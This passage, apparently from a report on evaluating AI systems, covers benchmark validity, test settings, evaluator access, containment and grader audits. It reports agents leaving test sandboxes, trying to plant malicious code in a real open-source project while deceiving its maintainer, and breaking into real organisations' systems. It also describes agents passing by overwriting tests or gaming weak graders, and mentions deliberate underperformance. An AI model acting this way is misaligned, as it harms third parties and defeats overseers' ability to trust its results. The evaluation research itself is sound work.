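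Five of the top agents also had OSWorld rankings. Among these five, Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last in both the OSWorld and user rankings. UI-TARS-1.5 was second on OSWorld and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third, but users reversed the two. (A chart in the same paper puts UI-TARS-1.5 fourth, behind OpenAI's Operator.) Wang and colleagues call the reversals striking, but a buyer who used OSWorld to choose among these five would still have picked the users' favorite.

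The choice of tasks explains at least part of the difference. Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that did not, then calculated new ratings for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others. Users cared most about correctness, but they also liked agents that fixed their own mistakes and asked sensible questions.

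The votes are closer to everyday use than OSWorld's fixed tasks, but they aren't a record of people doing their own work. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants who had to come up with tasks for the study.

### What a summary score can hide

When a benchmark covers several abilities, the reviewer also needs to know how the summary score combines them. HELM's original mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across scenarios, so it depends on which models are compared. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) likens it to a Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn points for every rival they outrank. Both methods can reverse the order of two models when others join the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on two scenarios out of three. With only these two models, A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. The testers then add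 models C and D, which both lose to A and B on the first two scenarios but place between B and A on the third, where B is best. A's mean win rate stays at 0.67, while B's rises to 0.78, putting B ahead.

| Models in the comparison | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.67 | 0.78 |

B now ranks above A, although neither model's answers have changed. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) gave this dependence on the other models as one reason for switching to a plain average. They also noted that tiny differences in scenario scores can reverse ranks.

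The model with the highest average score may not be the best at what a user needs. In the first HELM Capabilities results, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first out of 22 models with an average of 0.679, mainly because of its high mathematics score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just behind at 0.674 and was the best at general knowledge and graduate-level science. DeepSeek v3 was the best at conversation. Palmyra-X-004 was the best at following instructions but averaged only 0.609. Gemini would also have lost its lead if it had scored 2.5 points lower out of 100 on just one of the five scenarios.

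None of the five scenarios tests safety, which HELM covers on a separate leaderboard. Adding a safety score to the average might not reveal a dangerous model. A model that scores 0.80 on each of the five abilities but only 0.30 on safety would average about 0.72, which ranks it above a safer model that scores 0.70 on everything. If a release depends on safety, the developer should set a separate minimum for the safety score.

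*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the original HELM paper, states that a single number can simplify decisions, but that no one way of combining scores suits everyone. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so a reviewer should check whether its leaderboards include the model in question.

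### Virology scores and a laboratory trial

Tasks can look relevant without predicting what happens outside the test. The relationship between a score and an outside outcome is called criterion validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also considers incremental validity, which is whether a benchmark adds information beyond general measures of a model's ability. If a virology benchmark adds none, a high score on it may reflect only the model's general ability.

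Biology offers an unusually direct test of whether scores predict outcomes. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Current models also score well above experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model scored 52% on the text-only questions, tied for third among 13 models, compared with 21.1% for experts. But people worried about biological weapons want to know whether a model could help a novice do the laboratory work.

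Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Of these, 77 had access to leading mid-2025 models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

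Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

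This result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have reduced the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial still did not produce the large effect many experts expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmark questions, which experts wrote in technical language, don't test whether a novice knows what to ask or can recognise a bad answer. Some participants also made limited use of the models; 40% of those with access never uploaded an image.

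Difficulty using the models is probably not the whole explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices similar models and eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. The models alone often scored even higher than the novices using them, so the novices did not get all the help they could have. But they still got far more help with these problems than Hong and colleagues' participants appear to have got in the laboratory.

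Some of the missing benefit was due to bad advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

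Choosing the pieces is a computer task, so a benchmark could include it. The virology scores had not revealed this weakness. OpenAI's new BioBasicsBench tests agents on 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) explains that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

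The trial is weak evidence about models released in late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written questions better. A developer therefore can't cite the 5.2% to show that a new model is safe. Success in the laboratory is also an imperfect measure of harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

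METR's article, by one of the trial's authors, explains that low benchmark scores helped developers rule out some risks when models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks, the scores can't show whether the danger is real. But developers can hardly run such a trial before every release, since this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

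METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check how well the benchmarks predict real outcomes, and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. This could work when a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. It would be much riskier for a model with published weights, because the developer couldn't withdraw them if a trial revealed a danger six months later.

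## Setting the test conditions and the evaluator's access

Even on well-chosen tasks, the same model can get very different scores depending on how the test is run. A benchmark result is for one configuration, which includes the model version, reasoning setting, harness, tools, internet access, budget and safeguards. In Vals AI's tests, changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Verified by almost three points, and changing the budget can have a much larger effect. A score is therefore hard to interpret until the developer says how it ran the test.

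### Choosing each setting

The right settings depend mainly on whether the claim is about a product as people will use it or about the most a model could do.

| Setting | For a claim about the product | For a claim about the model's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version, as customers will get it | The most capable version available |
| Reasoning setting | The product's default | The highest |
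| Harness | The product's own | The one that gets the best results from this model |
| Tools | Those the product offers | Any that a skilled user or attacker could add |
| Internet access | Same as in the product | On if an attacker would have it, provided the test is contained |
| Budget | What a customer would pay | Increased until the score stops rising |
| Safeguards | On | Off |

A comparison between two models can use either column, as long as both models get the same treatment.

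Choosing which version of a model to test is often a compromise. Testing an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, gives evaluators more time before the release. But the developer may keep training the model, so the results may not hold for the released version. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time to act on the results.

Even the final version of a model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. A provider may shorten the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) or store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Best Practice* in July 2026. It recommends first running a few tasks and checking that the results are close to published scores.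 A large gap may mean the provider is running a degraded copy.

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Higher settings usually raise both the score and the cost. A company that will run its agent at a low setting shouldn't rely on a score from a high one. For a claim that a model can't do something, the highest setting is the safer choice, because an attacker could probably select it too.

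Tools can change which skill a test measures, as when agents completed OSWorld tasks by typing commands instead of clicking. If a booking agent will have only a web browser, evaluators should test it with only a browser. But if they are testing whether a model can break into computer networks, withholding standard penetration-testing tools would make the model look safer than it is.

### How much the budget matters

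The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

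No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could carry out the whole attack.

Token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also estimated the length, in human working time, of hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

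The effect of a larger inference budget varies a lot between benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual, all in the same harness. The benchmarks included TerminalBench (command-line tasks), FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

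| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't mean the token budget is unimportant for that benchmark, since 16 million tokens is already a large budget. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

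A model's score also depends on how it may use its budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was right.

Feedback and retries are realistic for a hacker, who can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but less so for the online shop's coding agent, which gets one attempt at each bug. Repeated submissions added an average of 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, so a score that includes them would probably overstate how many bugs the agent fixes for the shop.

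### When a score is only a lower bound

If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise by comparing the score at the maximum budget B with the score at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. Suppose a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million. Then g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6, so a larger budget would probably help. McFadyen and colleagues treat a g below 1 as weak growth. All six models had a g above 1 on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as did all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks at 50 million.

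A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, extra tokens in a single long attempt barely helped. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Time limits or a poor harness can also flatten a curve.

Evaluators can't increase budgets forever, and a very expensive success may not matter much. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost of one success is c/p. Suppose model A succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, at $40 per attempt, and model B succeeds in 20%, at $400 per attempt. B has four times the success rate, but A is more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because the expected cost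 of a success is $800 with A and $2,000 with B.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the money spent on it. If a failed attack alerts the defenders, the success rate on the first try matters more. Failures can also be expensive in ordinary work. Suppose one coding agent fixes 50% of bugs at $1 per attempt and another fixes 80% at $4. The first costs $2 per fix and the second $5. If an engineer must also review every patch, at $30 per review, the figures become $62 and $42.50, and the second agent is cheaper.

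### Refusals

Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but it solved 50% of the tasks it attempted. That rate may also be misleading, because the tasks it refused could be easier or harder than the rest. Without safeguards, it might solve anywhere from 30 to 70 of the 100.

The best way to find out whether refusals lowered a model's score is to repeat the test with safeguards off. That usually means turning off the filters around the model and using a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. Where this isn't possible, evaluators should at least report how many tasks the model refused. Some refusals are hard to spot, so the International Network recommends reading records of failed runs and searching them for typical refusal phrases.

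The same 40 refusals would be good results in a test of the safeguards. A developer that plans to release a model with safeguards needs both tests, because the score without safeguards shows how much harm they have to prevent.

### A shared harness or a tuned one

A harness can determine whether a model finishes a long task. As an agent works, the record of its actions grows until the model can't take in any more. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the record so that the agent can continue without losing important information. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges in a harness with compaction, so testing the model without it would have understated what the model could do.

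The argument for using one harness for every model is that differences in the scores are then more likely to come from the models. When METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, it uses the same tasks, grading and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models instead of comparing new results with old ones.

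A shared harness may suit one model better than another. Suppose agent A scores 60% in a shared harness and 62% in one tuned for it, while agent B scores 50% and 70%. A is better in the shared harness, but a company that will use a tuned harness should choose B. If the tasks measure a dangerous ability, the decision to release B should also be based on its 70% score.

Using a single token budget for all models can also distort comparisons. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Its estimate of progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

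Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but how far they standardise the prompts and settings used to produce them should depend on what they want to learn. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

For comparisons between agents, OpenAI suggests choosing several standard harnesses in advance as an alternative to using just one, so that a harness that suits a model poorly is less likely to decide the result. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to test its models in at least Codex, its coding agent, rather than only in a more basic setup. Codex results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since it might do better in another harness.

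If evaluators tune prompts until a model does well on certain tasks, its score on those tasks will be too high. The International Network recommends using two to five tasks for initial experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These are rough guidelines, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, so the final score would depend on about 22 to 32 of them, each worth 3 to 5 percentage points.

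### What evaluators need from the developer

Outside evaluators can choose only among the settings that the developer makes available. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has provided early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards, some of its own test results and, for several organisations, reasoning traces. These traces record a model's intermediate reasoning, which can help evaluators tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. Evaluators who know which tools and instructions the product will have can reproduce them in their tests. They can also compare their results with the developer's to check whether their test understates what the model can do.

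Evaluators also need enough time to build a suitable harness and repeat failed tests, which they usually can't do in three weeks or less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A longer period may delay the release, and the model may change considerably in the meantime. Repeating some of the tests on the final version would help show whether the earlier results still apply.

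The Code requires the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes the access from the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs, outputs and reasoning traces; checkpoints; versions with safeguards off | The product's instructions and tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
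| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access to the model's internal calculations | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Major advances where the release depends on the results |

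Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompts miss. It is especially relevant when the developer will publish the weights, because others could then fine-tune the model too. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss itself to estimate the worst case. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills.

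The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these standards. This is their interpretation, based on public information, and they warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. They consider AL2 achievable now, since companies have already offered many parts of it. AL3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had received white-box access to a closed model. Deeper access also increases the risk that evaluators will leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, although developers can limit this risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

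Access doesn't make evaluators fully independent. OpenAI's sample contract terms require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing results about unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. A reviewer should still find out whether the evaluators were free to publish unfavourable results.

### What public access can support

Anyone can test a released model through its public API, the connection that lets other software use it. Such testing is suitable for claims about the released product, such as how many bugs it fixes or which of two products does better on the same tasks, and for checking whether safeguards stop attackers who have only public access.

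An evaluator with only public access can show that a model has a dangerous ability if the model completes a harmful task with its safeguards on. But the evaluator can't use a failure to show that the model lacks the ability, because the safeguards may have caused the failure. Rate limits may also keep the sample too small for a reliable result. If the public API opens only on release day, the test comes too late to inform the original release decision.

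The API may also differ from the product people use. A chatbot or coding agent adds its own instructions, tools and filters, so even an accurate API result may not apply to it. To support a claim about the product, evaluators need to test all of it.

### Realistic tests and containment

Internet access makes some tests more realistic, because human hackers can download tools and look things up. AISI gave agents live internet access partly for this reason. It also turned off the developers' filters for hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

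In July 2026, some agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it should have reconsidered that judgement sooner.

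Other incidents happened in tests that were meant to be offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed.

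Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, which it sets out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests have no internet access by default, and Anthropic considers exceptions case by case. Evaluators must check before each evaluation that the environment is isolated and confirm that the tasks can be solved. They must also tell the model what it may and may not do, and use live monitoring to stop a run that goes too far. AISI also now requires a reason for turning on internet access and is adding live monitoring.

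Some of these precautions also make scores more accurate. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe there was no permitted way to complete the task. That could have encouraged the agent to break the rules, and would also have made a failure hard to interpret.

Removing internet access can also make a test less realistic. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It dropped some public benchmarks or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Results from before and after such a change come from different test configurations, so a newer model's lower score may not mean it is less capable.

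An offline test is right for a product that works offline. It can also work for many office tasks if evaluators build copies of the websites involved, as OSWorld 2.0 does. A claim that a model is unable to do something is harder to support with an offline test, because an attacker can use the whole internet, while an isolated agent has only the tools and documents that evaluators thought to include. Evaluators can supply more of these, but a low score still doesn't rule out that the model could succeed online.

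Live monitoring also affects the results. If a monitor stops 15 of 100 runs and the grader counts them all as failures, a model that succeeds in 40 of the others scores 40%, though it might have reached 55%. The report should list stopped runs separately. For a release decision, these runs may matter more than the score, because they are evidence of what the model does when it can't easily finish a task within the rules.

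## Deciding what counts as success and failure

A grader can accept a wrong or incomplete answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). Both errors are common, even in benchmarks that AI companies have cited in major releases, and people usually find them only by reading individual tasks and answers.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define two conditions that a benchmark for agents should meet. It has task validity if a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark's designers want to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an attempt if and only if the system did the task. Each condition can fail in either direction:

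| Condition | Problem that makes scores too low | Problem that makes scores too high |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The instructions leave out something the system needs to know | A system without the ability can find a shortcut |
| Outcome validity | False failures | False passes |

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, lacked task validity. Some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing at all passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent would score 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The database really should stay unchanged, but leaving it alone takes no knowledge of the airline's rules.

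Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how designers report results. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven, and with reporting in all ten. Some of the errors were large:

- In SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, an agent could replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
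- KernelBench tests code for graphics chips. Its grader varied the numbers in the input but not their arrangement, and so overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- CVE-Bench tests attacks on websites. One attack makes a database pause, and the grader accepted any pause command in the database's log as proof, even if the command had never run. This raised scores by 32.5 points until Zhu and colleagues fixed it.

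The errors can also understate performance, as when changes to live websites made one agent's score on OSWorld's browser tasks 28 points too low.

A checklist can miss problems that appear only in individual tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, partly because a developer had already fixed each issue, so the tasks seemed solvable. But the developer's tests came from the same change as the fix, so they could depend on choices nobody else would know about. OpenAI later found many tasks with this problem.

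### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, when the best scores on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

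The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention. The remaining seven had various other problems.

In one task, a user of the code-checking tool pylint asks for its diagrams to show Python type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original developer wrote as part of the fix, but the name doesn't appear in the user's request. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests start, before they check its diagrams.

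In another task, from the mathematics library sympy, the issue describes a function that misses one solution to a certain kind of equation. The original developer fixed that problem and two others in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the issue but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two, which the issue didn't mention.

The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that engineers reviewed. Those 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, since the engineers didn't review the other 362. Tests that reject most correct answers are probably rare among those 362, because o3 usually passed them. But o3 might have passed some of them because the tests were too easy. Auditing tasks that a model often fails is therefore a good way to find false failures, but it is likely to miss false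 passes.

The flaws also affect how to read today's top scores. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 in Vals AI's run, so it passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. It might have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or it might have seen the solutions in training, as OpenAI found some earlier models had. Either way, gains above roughly 84% are weak evidence of better programming.

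### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. The choice seemed careful because, according to Scale Labs, human experts had written a list of requirements for each task and checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

Later in 2026, OpenAI audited Pro's 731 public tasks as well. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged tasks that might be broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis.

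| Stage | Tasks judged broken or possibly broken | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If reviewers had checked a random sample of 60 of those tasks and found no flaws, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

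Three of the four main problems can cause false failures: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit a requirement, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, causes false passes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by OpenAI's agents. The agents were therefore less likely than the engineers to object to weak tests, which matters if a developer plans to rely on AI audits.

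The highest-scoring model at the time passed 587 of these 731 tasks, or 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, 219 are broken and 512 are sound. Even if the model passed all 512 sound tasks, its other 75 passes must have come from broken ones. It could also have passed all 219 broken tasks and only 368 sound ones.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the 219 broken tasks | 75 | 219 |
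| Passes on the 512 sound tasks | 512 | 368 |
| Pass rate on the sound tasks | 100% | 72% |

The total score alone can't narrow this range. A developer that knows which tasks are broken can recalculate the score without them, but the result may still be misleading if the auditors looked mainly at failures. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. Auditors review its 100 failures and remove 60 tasks as unfair, which raises the score from 80% to 400/440, or 91%. If they had also reviewed the passes and found that 40 should have failed, the score would have been 360/440, or 82%.

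### Passing code that is wrong

TestJack, an automated auditing system, looks for the false passes that OpenAI's first audit was likely to miss. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, applied it to 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent lists what the instructions require and writes a test for each requirement it suspects the patch violates. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the model's patch fails it. A second agent checks that the instructions require the tested behaviour.

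TestJack rejected 1,545 of the attempts, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

Four in five of the rejections behind the 34.4% figure come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming tasks. Its designers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests copied from old projects, but that evidently didn't solve the problem.

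One of the rejected patches was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, which requires a new column in the database. The model wrote code that used the column but never created it, so the server could not store the images. The patch passed because the benchmark's only graded test checked whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`.

In another task, the model has to write code for the Open Library website that moves users' notes from one book record to another and reports how many it could not move because of a conflict. The model's code always reports one conflict. The benchmark's test contains exactly one, so the code passes, but it would give the wrong number if there were two. Yao and colleagues don't claim the model did this on purpose, and the words "one failure" in the instructions may have misled it.

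The lower pass rates in the table may still be wrong, because TestJack examines only passes and so can lower a score but never raise it. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found many tests that were too strict, the true rate could be above 36.4%. TestJack also relies on the reference solution being correct, so it can't detect an error that the solution shares.

Vague instructions are another difficulty. A DeepSWE task about a monitoring tool requires an alert after several successful checks in a row. The instructions don't specify whether the alert should show the number of successes or reset it to zero first. The reference solution resets it, while all seven passing attempts report the number. TestJack attributes a failure to the instructions when they don't state a requirement and most models miss it. The rule is sensible, but several models can also overlook the same obvious requirement.

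Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that audits a few attempts at each task and reuses the new tests on the rest. It cost about 15% as much as the full audit and caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected on three benchmarks. But the full audit had also rejected only about half of the attempts that the cheaper method rejected. The cheaper method is therefore better suited to choosing attempts for closer review than to correcting a score.

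### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can do everything the instructions require and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

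The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for each model's patches by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score.

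Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the problem. Whether all of these are false passes depends on what the developer claims. A working patch with poor style is a true pass if the claim is that the model fixes bugs, but a false pass if the claim is that the model can replace a contributor.

The online shop from earlier wants engineers to accept at least 70% of its agent's patches. METR's maintainers accepted slightly less than 70% of human developers' patches, so the shop's threshold might be stricter than it realises. The shop could check this by mixing some of its own engineers' old patches into the test without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

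METR's study is less informative about the newest models, because the most recent one it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent also had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct answer, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected answers were correct. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

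### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a patch, and less serious quality criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

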